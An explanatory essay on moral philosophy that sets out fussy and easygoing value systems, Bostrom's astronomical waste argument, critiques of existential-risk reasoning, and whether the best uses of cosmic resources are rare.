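# Fussy value systems and astronomical waste

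## What makes a value system fussy

A value system is fussy if only a narrow range of possible futures comes close in value to the best one humanity could reach, and easygoing if a wide range of likely futures does. Moorhouse and MacAskill gave the terms these meanings in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), where they considered how good the future is likely to be if humanity survives. The worry behind their question appeared earlier, in Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument that any delay in settling the stars wastes an astronomical amount of value.

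A choice between two prospects illustrates the idea. The first is a guarantee of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. The second is a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well humanity's future could go.

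Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible value systems are fussy, and that on a fussy value system the gamble is better than many futures that would be wonderful to live in. They grant that choosing the gamble is not intuitively obvious, and taking the guarantee looks sensible.

### Reading a value off a gamble

The same kind of gamble serves as a measuring instrument. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. To place some other future between them, one varies the odds. With a 99.9% chance of the best feasible future the gamble may well be better than the future in question, and with a 0.1% chance it may well be worse. Somewhere in between lies a probability p at which the two are equally good, and p is then the value of that future. In the notation of MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs:

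v(F) = p if and only if F ~ (pB, (1 − p)E)

Here F is the future in question, B the best feasible future, E extinction, and ~ means "equally good".

The 60–40 gamble has a value of 0.6 on this scale, so it is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia only if that utopia is worth less than 0.6. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill put common-sense utopia at 0.8 for value systems with a cap on total value, which makes the guarantee better, and at 0.0001 for one with no cap, which makes the gamble worth 6,000 times as much as the guarantee.

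A future with a value of at least 0.5 counts as mostly-great, and one with a value of at least 0.9 counts as near-best. Even if the prize is only a near-best future, the 60–40 gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than any future below the mostly-great threshold. That threshold has no special importance, since going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

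These numbers already reflect caution about risk. If guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than the 60–40 gamble because the gamble is too dangerous, then by definition its value is above 0.6. Someone who gives it a value of 0.1 therefore cannot call the guarantee better.

### Fussy and easygoing

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a value system fussy if the futures it counts as mostly great are very unlikely, given a reasonable probability distribution over the ways the future could go. That distribution is conditional on humanity surviving and on people putting no more serious effort than they do today into bringing about the very best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest "less than 1%" as an illustration of "very unlikely", but fussiness comes in degrees and the definition doesn't depend on that exact figure.

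The condition about effort concerns the motive of promoting whatever is best because it is best. A parent who wants her children to thrive is not acting on this motive, nor is a company that settles Mars for profit, though either might improve the future. Without this condition, the definition would confuse how narrow the range of great futures is with how well people steer towards it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a great future to an uninhabited island that an expedition hopes to reach. A skilled navigator makes arrival more likely but does not make the island bigger. Someone can therefore hold a fussy value system and still be optimistic, if they expect future people to work out what is best and pursue it.

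How fussy a value system is depends on how often the thing it values occurs when nobody is trying especially hard to produce it, so fussiness depends on facts about the world as well as the values themselves. Someone who cared only that people go on reading and writing would have very narrow values, but those values would be easygoing because almost any surviving civilisation would satisfy them.

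For a similar reason, MacAskill ties the top of the scale, the 99.99th percentile, to the probabilities of an observer far better informed than anyone today, though still unable to predict chaotic events. If each reader's present beliefs fixed the percentile, no reader could discover that the best feasible future was better than she had thought. Nor could anyone get closer to the best feasible future if the percentile rose whenever prospects improved.

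### Futures that resist ranking

Inferring values from gambles requires four assumptions from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. MacAskill applies them to the goodness of prospects, whereas the original theory applied them to a person's preferences.

- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: small enough changes in probability do not cause jumps in the ranking. This rules out a value system on which any risk of extinction, however tiny, outweighs the whole gain from common-sense utopia to the best feasible future. On such a system no p would balance the two sides.
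- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison, in the same proportion, leaves the order as it was.
- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.

Completeness is the most criticised axiom. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" as an idealisation. It also cites Robert Aumann, who in 1962 found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people ought to rank things. MacAskill concedes that it is a very substantive assumption.

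The usual argument that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another comes from Joseph Raz, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) sets out. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the two careers do not appear to be equal either.

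Whole futures look at least as hard to compare as careers. If a common-sense utopia seems neither better nor worse than a galaxy of solitary, contemplative minds that live for a million years, adding one more good concert to the utopia would hardly make it the better of the two.

Without completeness, a set of value functions can sometimes replace the single one, and McCarthy and colleagues study when this is possible. One prospect is then at least as good as another only if every function in the set ranks it so. Independence and continuity guarantee such a set in simpler cases, but not in spaces of uncountable dimension. If every function puts the best feasible future above extinction, we can rescale each to run from 0 to 1, and a future gets a range of values instead of a single p.

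How much this matters depends on the width of the range. If a future's values range from 0.3 to 0.7, there is no fact about whether it is mostly great, because the threshold lies within that range. A future with values from 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻³ is far short of the best on every function in the set. So moderate incompleteness seems to make the distinction between fussy and easygoing value systems less sharp, but the distinction remains.

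Severe incompleteness would be a bigger problem, because the 99.99th percentile is a position in an ordering, and there may be no such position if the leading candidates for the best future can't be ranked against each other. The zero point could also fail. Some philosophers hold that two worlds are incomparable if they differ only in whether a certain person exists, whatever that person's life is like. On such a view, extinction may have no ranking against a future with people in it.

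Not everyone accepts that Raz's example shows incomparability. John Broome treats such cases as vagueness, so that it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Ruth Chang argues that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". On either view, futures still lack a single exact p.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) also gives a direct argument for completeness. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and two people face one of two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin. In the split lottery, one person becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which person gets which life. In the matched lottery, heads makes both of them artists, with slightly better lives than the artist has in the split lottery, and tails makes both of them bankers. Every outcome of one lottery is incomparable with every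 outcome of the other, which suggests that neither lottery is better. Yet both lotteries give each person an equal chance of an artist's life and a banker's life, and the artist's life is better in the matched lottery. The matched lottery is therefore better for each person, so it ought to be better overall.

Tarsney and colleagues conclude that incomparability is the source of the problem, and they extend the argument to comparisons between larger and smaller populations, which arise when comparing rival futures. They say the most natural response for a defender of incomparability is to reject the principle that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the other.

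In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) reach a similar conclusion from language. They argue that all comparative expressions, including "better than", obey a principle that rules out incomparable things. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to the arguments in that paper that assume anything good is better than anything not good, and the dispute remains open. Scores near the middle of the scale require a complete or nearly complete ranking, but scores very close to 0 can hold even if the ranking is quite imprecise.

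### Short of the best, or worse than nothing

"Almost all outcomes are bad" can mean that almost all outcomes fall far short of the best one, with values such as 0.01, or that almost all are worse than extinction, with values below 0. Calling a value system fussy implies only the first.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list moral outlooks on which today's world is deeply flawed. Cosmopolitans object that millions of children die of easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers object that most people follow the wrong faith or none. People who hold these outlooks think the world has lost a large part of its potential value, but they need not think it would be better if everyone died.

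A future can even be wonderful in absolute terms and score almost nothing. On some value systems, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that human civilisation could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then score one 20-billionth of the maximum, assuming that the other galaxies would not otherwise serve extremely good ends. If astronomers found twice as many galaxies within reach, the score would halve, although nobody's life would be any worse.

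Moorhouse makes the same point when answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He warns that describing a future as a tiny fraction as good as the best one makes it sound barren or neutral, even though it could be far better than today's world and all the joy in it would be real.

What people should hope for depends heavily on whether the score is positive or negative. If surviving futures mostly score between 0 and 0.01, preventing extinction still does some good, but if they mostly score below 0, extinction may be less bad than survival.

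### A ranking is not a rule

Scores rank futures by how good they are, but working out what anyone ought to do takes a further step. MacAskill illustrates this by distinguishing hoping from choosing. Someone may think the 60–40 gamble is the more valuable prospect, and so hope it comes about, yet believe it would be wrong to choose it because nobody may take such risks with other people's lives.

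Someone can have a fussy value system without being a consequentialist, who believes that only the value of outcomes makes an act right or wrong. They can rank the best feasible future far above all the others and still believe that promises, rights and obligations to people alive now limit what they may do to reach it. They can also satisfice, or choose an option that is good enough, which changes how they choose between futures without changing how they rank them.

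Some moral views don't rank futures by impartial goodness at all, so the term "fussy" doesn't apply to them. MacAskill doubts that many people can do entirely without such a ranking. He suspects that any plausible moral view needs some way to make sense of the claim that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion somewhat unhappy people.

### Five futures for comparison

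The effect of a value system is easiest to see when the examples are held fixed. The amounts below are stipulated for illustration, and nobody has estimated them. One unit is the value of the goods in a common-sense utopia around a single star, and about 10²² stars are within reach.

| Future | What it contains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No people and no morally valuable successors | 0 |
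| Common-sense utopia | A hundred billion free and happy people in one solar system | 1 unit |
| Wide utopia | The same society around every reachable star | 10²² units |
| Flawed best future | Every reachable star at its best use, plus bads equal in size to 1 unit | Just under 10²⁴ units |
| Best feasible future | Every reachable star at its best use, worth 100 units each | 10²⁴ units |

Common-sense utopia and wide utopia differ only in scale. Wide utopia and the best feasible future occupy the same stars, but the best feasible future gets a hundred times as much out of each star. The flawed best future is the best feasible future plus enough suffering or other bads to exactly cancel the value of one common-sense utopia.

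Units measure how much of what matters a future contains. If a value system has a definite formula, the formula converts these units into a score on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Some value systems have only a principle and no formula, so a given future may have no definite score under them.

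## The astronomical waste argument

An advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support a vast number of happy lives, and until someone settles the stars, that energy goes to waste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many such lives each century of delay prevents. He concluded that utilitarians, who believe we ought to bring about as much well-being as possible, should care far more about whether humanity ever settles the stars than about how soon.

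### Counting the lives

Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it has 10¹³ stars. Humanity could perhaps reach a much larger region, but another civilisation would be more likely to get to parts of it first.

Around each star, a civilisation could build a planet-sized computer that performs 10⁴² operations a second. Bostrom takes the processing power of a human brain to be about 10¹⁷ operations a second or less, and thinks that simulating the person's surroundings would add little. The number of people who could live at any one time is then:

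10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom gives as roughly 10²⁹.

Some readers will doubt that a simulated person is a person, so Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans. If an average star can support 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster can hold 10²³ at a time, and each second of delay loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. He sets aside a much higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it relies on a use of energy far beyond any known technology. The exact numbers don't matter to Bostrom, as long as they are huge.

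### Why safety comes before speed

These figures seem to support speeding up technological progress. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add 10²⁹ lives, and hardly any charity could match that.

Bostrom rejects this conclusion because humanity might never settle the stars. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He says that reducing such risks by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. His only stated reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, but that is enough to derive the figure.

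Suppose that a settled supercluster would produce value at a steady rate until T years from now, and that P is the probability of settling it. Counting in years of output, the expected value is P × T. A safer plan that takes d years longer has an expected value of (P + 0.01) × (T − d). The two plans are equally good when:

d = 0.01T ÷ (P + 0.01)

Since P + 0.01 can't be more than 1, d is at least 0.01T. If T is a billion years, one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years. It is worth 20 million years if the safer plan has a 50% chance of success, because a delay makes no difference in the cases where humanity fails anyway.

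The delays people can cause last years or decades. By the same formula, reducing risk by about a millionth of a percentage point would justify a ten-year delay, and an even smaller reduction would be enough if P is low. Bostrom therefore tells utilitarians to replace "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk".

The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* gives an estimate by Paul Christiano that suggests delay loses even less. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so it would be surprising if its resources were decaying by more than about one part in 10 billion a year. At that rate, a decade of delay would lose about a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

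### The assumptions about value

Bostrom assumes that the future lives would be worth living. He calls this a weak assumption, since most people think even present lives usually meet it, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. Some views on which most lives are worse than nothing reverse the argument's conclusion.

Bostrom also assumes that value is aggregative, meaning that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist. Value could include friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, and need not consist of pleasure or satisfied desires. He also allows that part of the good may be something like diversity, which each extra person might increase by less and less. The conclusion still holds if some other significant part of the good adds up across people.

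The remaining condition is that a benefit doesn't count for less because it comes later. Bostrom says "some degree" of discounting would not change the conclusion, but he doesn't say how much. The loss can remain very large even at a fairly high rate. At 1% a year, a thousand years of discounting divides 10³⁸ lives by about 22,000, which still leaves more than 10³³.

The trade between safety and speed is much more sensitive to the rate. At the same 1% rate, each year of delay loses about 1% of everything that follows, so if success is already likely, one percentage point of safety justifies only about one year of delay. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years holds only if the rate is not much above a billionth a year.

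### If only actual people count

Many people doubt that anyone loses anything when a possible person never exists. On what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. Extinction would then be bad because it makes actual lives worse, and the absence of new people would not be a further loss.

If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He considers this comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important without outweighing everything else.

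But Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people alive today will survive that long below about 1%, since a breakthrough in halting ageing might come within decades. How much this matters depends on how much good enormous resources could do for one person. He points out that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, with no obvious point at which more resources would stop helping.

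If so, settling the stars has astronomical expected value for people alive today, but only if they live to see it. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the number of people who would die of old age during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to this trade-off for AI far more capable than humans. He finds that, from a person-affecting stance, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The paper leaves out the impersonal perspective, which led him to put safety first in 2003.

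### Demanding about scale alone

Bostrom's calculation counts worthwhile lives, regardless of what kind they are. Suppose that every settled star in the five futures supports the same number of people. Wide utopia and the flawed best future then have about as many lives as the best feasible future, so both score about 1. Common-sense utopia occupies one star out of 10²², so it scores 10⁻²². A fussy value system, on which most uses of resources are worth little compared with the best use, would give wide utopia a much lower score, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a value system.

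The assumption that the number of lives per star is equal across futures matters, because Bostrom estimates that a supercluster could support 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people as biological ones. If both kinds of life count equally, a supercluster full of biological humans has only 10⁻¹⁵ of the lives it could have had. Even if futures are valued only by their number of lives, a wide utopia can therefore be far worse than the best feasible future.

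Whether this demand for scale makes a value system fussy depends on how likely people are to settle the stars without aiming at the best outcome. Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that resources are useful for a vast range of goals, which makes expansion plausible though far from certain. A value system that simply counts lives is easygoing if most surviving civilisations would expand and fill the available space with worthwhile lives, but fussy if most would not expand or would fill that space with machines that feel nothing.

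### How "waste" came to mean more than delay

Bostrom's paper uses "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay, but later writers used it more broadly. In 2012, Carl Shulman used the phrase for the expected loss "if humanity were rendered extinct by a sudden asteroid impact", and in 2019 Siebe Rozendal called extinction an astronomical waste. According to the EA Forum entry that collects these examples, writers who use the phrase to argue for concern about the far future typically mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion. The entry suggests calling this wider idea "astronomical stakes".

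The wider meaning has a basis in Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers the drastic and permanent curtailment of potential as well as extinction. A civilisation that survived for billions of years but never left Earth would have suffered an existential catastrophe under this definition.

Christiano estimates that a year of delay loses at most about one part in 10 billion of the future's potential value, while failing to leave Earth loses almost all of it. The loss from a flawed settlement depends on what counts as a flaw. If only the number of worthwhile lives matters, a universe full of contented people with no art or curiosity loses nothing.

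### If the danger never passes

A vast future is worth protecting only if protection today makes a lasting difference. Doubts about this affect how much good anyone can do by making extinction less likely, but they don't change the scores above, since a future around one star still has 10⁻²² of the possible lives.

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) begins with a model in which each century of human life has value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

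Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The probability of extinction this century falls by fr. Surviving the century is worth v/r, counting the century itself, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. Even eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth no more than one extra century.

If the risk is 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01v/0.2, or about five years of human life at its present value. This is far less than Bostrom's figure of 10 million years, which would require the risk in every century to be about one in 10 million.

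The gain is larger if later centuries are worth more than this one. The value of a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed might grow with the cube of time. On that assumption, *High risk, low reward* estimates that cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 billion times as much if it is 0.02%. People who think the risk is higher therefore have less reason to think that preventing extinction this century has astronomical value.

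They can avoid this result by arguing that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries, even without growth. If the 20% risk lasts fifty centuries instead, the same cut is worth about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the risk fell.

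Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so early and so steeply. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but most pessimists worry more about engineered diseases and misaligned AI. A few colonies on Mars would offer little protection against either. He also thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk. He does not address the argument that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils.

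*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives one reply, quoting Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Even a 1% chance of reaching lasting safety soon would preserve about 1% of an astronomical value.

Thorstad answers that such concessions add up. If uncertainty about the time of perils lowers the value of acting today by three to ten orders of magnitude, the argument is less able to withstand other doubts, such as whether the future will be good. He adds that it matters which version of the hypothesis gets the small probability. This seems right, since a fall in risk five thousand years from now would add almost nothing to the value of acting today. The reply needs a reasonable chance of an early, steep and lasting fall.

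### If the effects of an action fade

Tarsney examines a related problem for longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future. Those effects may be so hard to predict that they contribute little to the expected value of anything we do now.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on existential risk would raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. To get this deliberately low figure, he assumes that humanity could raise the probability by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task for a thousand years, then multiplies that increase by the share of the labour that $1 million would buy.

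The benefit lasts only until some later event cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save, or another species might have evolved to replace humans if they had died out. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the probability that the benefit still remains after t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the spending is then:

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × ∫ (value of civilisation at time t) × e^(−rt) dt

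Here r works like a discount rate, but it reflects uncertainty rather than a preference for earlier benefits. Tarsney assumes that humanity will start settling the stars in a thousand years, expand at a tenth of the speed of light, and have 300 million people per star. Reducing existential risk then beats public health if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or roughly 1.3% a century. If humanity never leaves the solar system, r must be below about 0.000000012 a year, which Tarsney calls extremely demanding.

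He replies that nobody knows r, and that the smallest plausible values matter most. In the settlement model, lowering r from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ makes the spending on existential risk 10,000 times as valuable. A one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most a millionth per year are enough to make the spending at least 47 times as good as public health. A further one-in-a-million chance that settled stars support as many simulated people as Bostrom estimated makes it more than 100 billion times as good.

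Most of that advantage comes from a very unlikely combination of events, and many people doubt that anyone should act on such tiny probabilities. This worry is weaker if the money does more than Tarsney cautiously assumes, or if settlement and long-term safety are more likely than not. But an anonymous reviewer of his paper suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for the simulated people, which Tarsney considers overconfident. Choices like this one are borderline under his preferred theory of when people may ignore small probabilities.

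## When only the best use of resources counts

Bostrom counted worthwhile lives and set aside how good each would be. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible must care about both, since a star that supports billions of contented people might have supported something worth far more. On a linear view, the most value people could produce grows in proportion to their resources. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that linear views are fussy in two ways. On these views, a mostly-great future has to use most of the reachable universe, and use it for almost exactly the most valuable thing.

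### One best arrangement, repeated

The argument relies on a property called separability. Divide the reachable universe into parcels of resources, large enough that what happens in one makes no difference to how much the contents of another are worth. On a linear view, the value of the whole is then a plain sum:

V = v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is what people do with parcel i. No term depends on any other, so the sum is largest when every term is as large as possible. If the parcels hold similar resources, the same use is best for all of them. The best future therefore repeats a single arrangement of matter and energy as often as the resources allow, unless two arrangements are exactly tied for best, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think unlikely.

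The arrangement could be any size. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a planet whose history spans an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. People on such a planet could lead varied lives and affect one another in many ways. Separability implies only that a copy of the planet adds as much value as the original. Anyone who thinks the copy adds less rejects both separability and the linear view.

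The future's score is the share of reachable resources that people use, multiplied by their average yield as a fraction of the best possible yield. To score 0.5, a civilisation that gets the best possible yield needs 10 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and one that uses 90% of the galaxies must average about 56% of the best yield. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that "almost all" resources are necessary is slightly too strong, but half is enough only if people use that half perfectly.

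Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a reason extra galaxies might matter less, even to a total utilitarian. A total utilitarian might aim to maximise the chance of producing infinite value, or to strike deals with civilisations elsewhere that control far more than humanity ever could. People would try the most promising methods and partners first, so each further galaxy would add less. They reply that this would only reduce the need for scale. A future devoted to producing infinite value would still have to pursue something very specific and unusual.

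### Hedonium

Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, gave the name "hedonium" to computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" is the equivalent for pain. For people who value only pleasure and the absence of pain, hedonium is the best arrangement of resources.

Shulman first pointed out that little of the available energy produces any feeling today. The Sun gives out many orders of magnitude more energy than life on Earth uses, and animals' nervous systems use only a small part of that. Better computers could run copies of those nervous systems on far less energy, and designers could then remove whatever in the software doesn't contribute to pleasure. He concluded that if a civilisation spent even a modest share of a galaxy's resources on hedonium or dolorium, the humans and animals on all its planets would contribute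 negligibly to the total.

A hedonistic utilitarian could therefore approximate the value of a settled galaxy as:

(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

H is the pleasure hedonium yields per joule, and D is the pain dolorium yields per joule. By default, Shulman expected H to equal D. Deadly injury may hurt more than sex pleases because an animal loses more offspring by dying than it gains from one mating, but a designer need not copy that imbalance. He found the expected equality encouraging, since quite weak benevolence might then be enough to produce more hedonium than dolorium.

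His optimism concerns whether the total is positive. A civilisation that spent 1% of its energy on hedonium and none on dolorium would be vastly better than extinction but score only about 0.01. A commenter on Shulman's post argued that we should expect even less hedonium than that, because if many cultures compete to settle space, those that spend their energy on bliss will lose ground to those that spend it on reproducing.

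Few people want a universe full of hedonium, but a linear view can value things other than pleasure. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* mentions a broader term, "utilitronium", which also covers the equivalent arrangement on other theories, such as one that values satisfied preferences. On each of these theories, separability implies that there is a best arrangement of resources to repeat.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that "the most pleasure per joule" means anything definite. He compares it to asking whether a joule could produce more units of fear or more units of pride. One proposal is to define a unit of pleasure as the smallest difference a person can notice. But building a machine to register as many noticeable differences as possible might seem like cheating if the machine felt nothing especially strong.

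This is a serious problem for any precise ranking of exotic machines. We can use a person's choices between gambles on different futures to assign values to those futures without a unit of pleasure, but only if that person can already say which arrangements are better. The problem is less serious for large differences, because we don't need an exact unit to believe that a galaxy of joyful minds contains more pleasure than one contented village.

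### How the five futures score

The linear view scores each future by dividing its units by the 10²⁴ units of the best feasible future. The table shows these scores next to the earlier ones, which counted only lives.

| Future | Score by number of lives | Score on the linear view |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁴ |
| Wide utopia | About 1 | 0.01 |
| Flawed best future | About 1 | 1 − 10⁻²⁴ |
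| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 |

The value of wide utopia changes the most. A guaranteed wide utopia is only as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of extinction. For a guaranteed common-sense utopia, the equivalent chance of the best feasible future falls to one in 10²⁴. Discomfort with such gambles is a main reason for capping value.

Upgrading only a few stars to the best use barely helps. If a share h of the stars were put to the best use and the rest held common-sense utopias, the score would be h + (1 − h)/100, so about 49.5% of all stars would have to be put to the best use for the future to count as mostly great.

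Small flaws matter much less on the linear view, where the bads in the flawed best future lower its score by only one part in 10²⁴.

Wide utopia scores 0.01 only because of the example's assumption that the best use of a star is worth a hundred times as much as a common-sense utopia. If the best use were worth only twice as much, wide utopia would score 0.5 and count as mostly great. The second demand of the linear view therefore depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than the ones people are likely to choose.

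### How rare are the best uses?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is large because value per unit of resource probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the best use of a joule is worth a thousand times as much as the worst, and each doubling of value roughly halves the number of uses that reach it. Then only about one use in a thousand yields at least half as much as the best, and a civilisation that spread its energy over all the uses at random would score about 0.007. If values were instead spread evenly between zero and the best, half of all uses would yield at least half as much as the best, and the same civilisation would score 0.5.

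Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are fat-tailed, and that the benefits per dollar of different health programmes seem to be as well. These comparisons are suggestive at most, because having wealth or citations tends to bring more of them, and it is not obvious that the value of experiences grows in a similar way.

Their more direct evidence is what people report about their own lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. But they add that the two men had very similar brains, and that nobody knows what other kinds of mind could feel.

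Some theories of pleasure rule out a long upper tail. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites Epicurean views on which pleasure reaches its limit when pain is absent. If these views are right, no experience could be a hundred times better than perfect contentment.

Even then, value per joule could vary enormously, because on Bostrom's figures simulated people would need far less energy than biological ones. This variation makes great futures rare only if civilisations tend not to choose simulated minds, and a civilisation that wanted to do more with its energy might well choose them for its own reasons.

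The definition of the best feasible future also limits how demanding the linear view can be. The top of the scale is the 99.99th percentile, so an arrangement raises it only if there is at least about a one in 10,000 chance that people will fill most of the reachable universe with something close to that arrangement. If the chance is smaller, the best feasible future is less valuable and other futures score higher.

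### Comparing the best moments of a life

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) hypothesize that people's most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. In 2019 they tried to measure this range by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to complete a survey. They kept 97 of the 110 responses after removing those from likely bots and from people who had not taken the survey seriously.

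Respondents described their most intense pleasures and pains and rated them on a slider from 0 to 10. For pain, the main question was "how many times worse" the most painful experience had been than the second most painful, and a matching question covered pleasure. The median answer to both was 2. Further exclusions left 77 people for each question, and at least three quarters of each sample gave a ratio of 1.5 or more.

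Six or seven doublings make a hundredfold range. If each person's experiences are drawn independently from a power law, a median ratio of 2 also implies that doubling the intensity halves the number of experiences at least that intense, as in the thousandfold example. In a different test, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy simulated people whose experiences followed either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier upper tail. The lognormal version matched the answers about pleasure better, whether each simulated person remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences.

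The survey gives some reason to think that the usual 0–10 scales don't capture large differences near the top. Among respondents with consistent answers, 88% gave a higher ratio for pleasure than their own slider scores implied, and 86% did so for pain. But the same mismatch would appear if people exaggerate when they estimate ratios. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that respondents may exaggerate, be bad with ratios, or remember their second most intense experience poorly. The survey was a small pilot study and can't show which explanation is right.

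They also discuss an evolutionary argument against their hypothesis. Strong feelings presumably use energy, so evolution would have made them only as strong as needed to guide behaviour. They reply that many causes of pleasure or pain could occasionally coincide, and that a brain able to register all of them at once would need a much wider range than it normally uses.

Neither side of this dispute can settle how good the best use of a galaxy would be, because designers of artificial minds don't face the constraints of evolution and a survey of humans covers only human brains. Knutsson adds that the greatest total pleasure need not come from the most intense experiences, because hardware might produce more pleasure by running many milder ones. A fat tail in the intensity of human feelings is therefore weak evidence for a fat tail in value per joule.

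### Uncertainty about the tail

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that someone who is merely unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed already has a fat-tailed expected distribution. Their argument doesn't depend on a survey.

The mathematics is correct. Give probability q to a fat-tailed distribution and 1 − q to a thin-tailed one. The chance that a use of resources is worth more than x is then:

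P(X > x) = q × P_fat(X > x) + (1 − q) × P_thin(X > x)

As x grows, the thin-tailed term shrinks much faster than the fat-tailed term, so the mixture's tail has the shape of the fat tail multiplied by q and stays fat even when q is small.

Even so, most futures need not fall far short of the best. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use of a star is worth 100 units, and a 90% chance that it is worth only 1.25. Wide utopia yields 1 unit per star either way. As a fraction of the best, it has a 90% chance of scoring 0.8, which is easily enough to count as mostly great, and a 10% chance of scoring 0.01.

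The result is different for choices between gambles. On average, the best use is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1.25, or about 11 units per star, and 10 of those units come from the 10% chance that it is worth 100. Guaranteeing wide utopia is therefore only as good as a 9% chance of the best feasible future, whatever that turns out to be.

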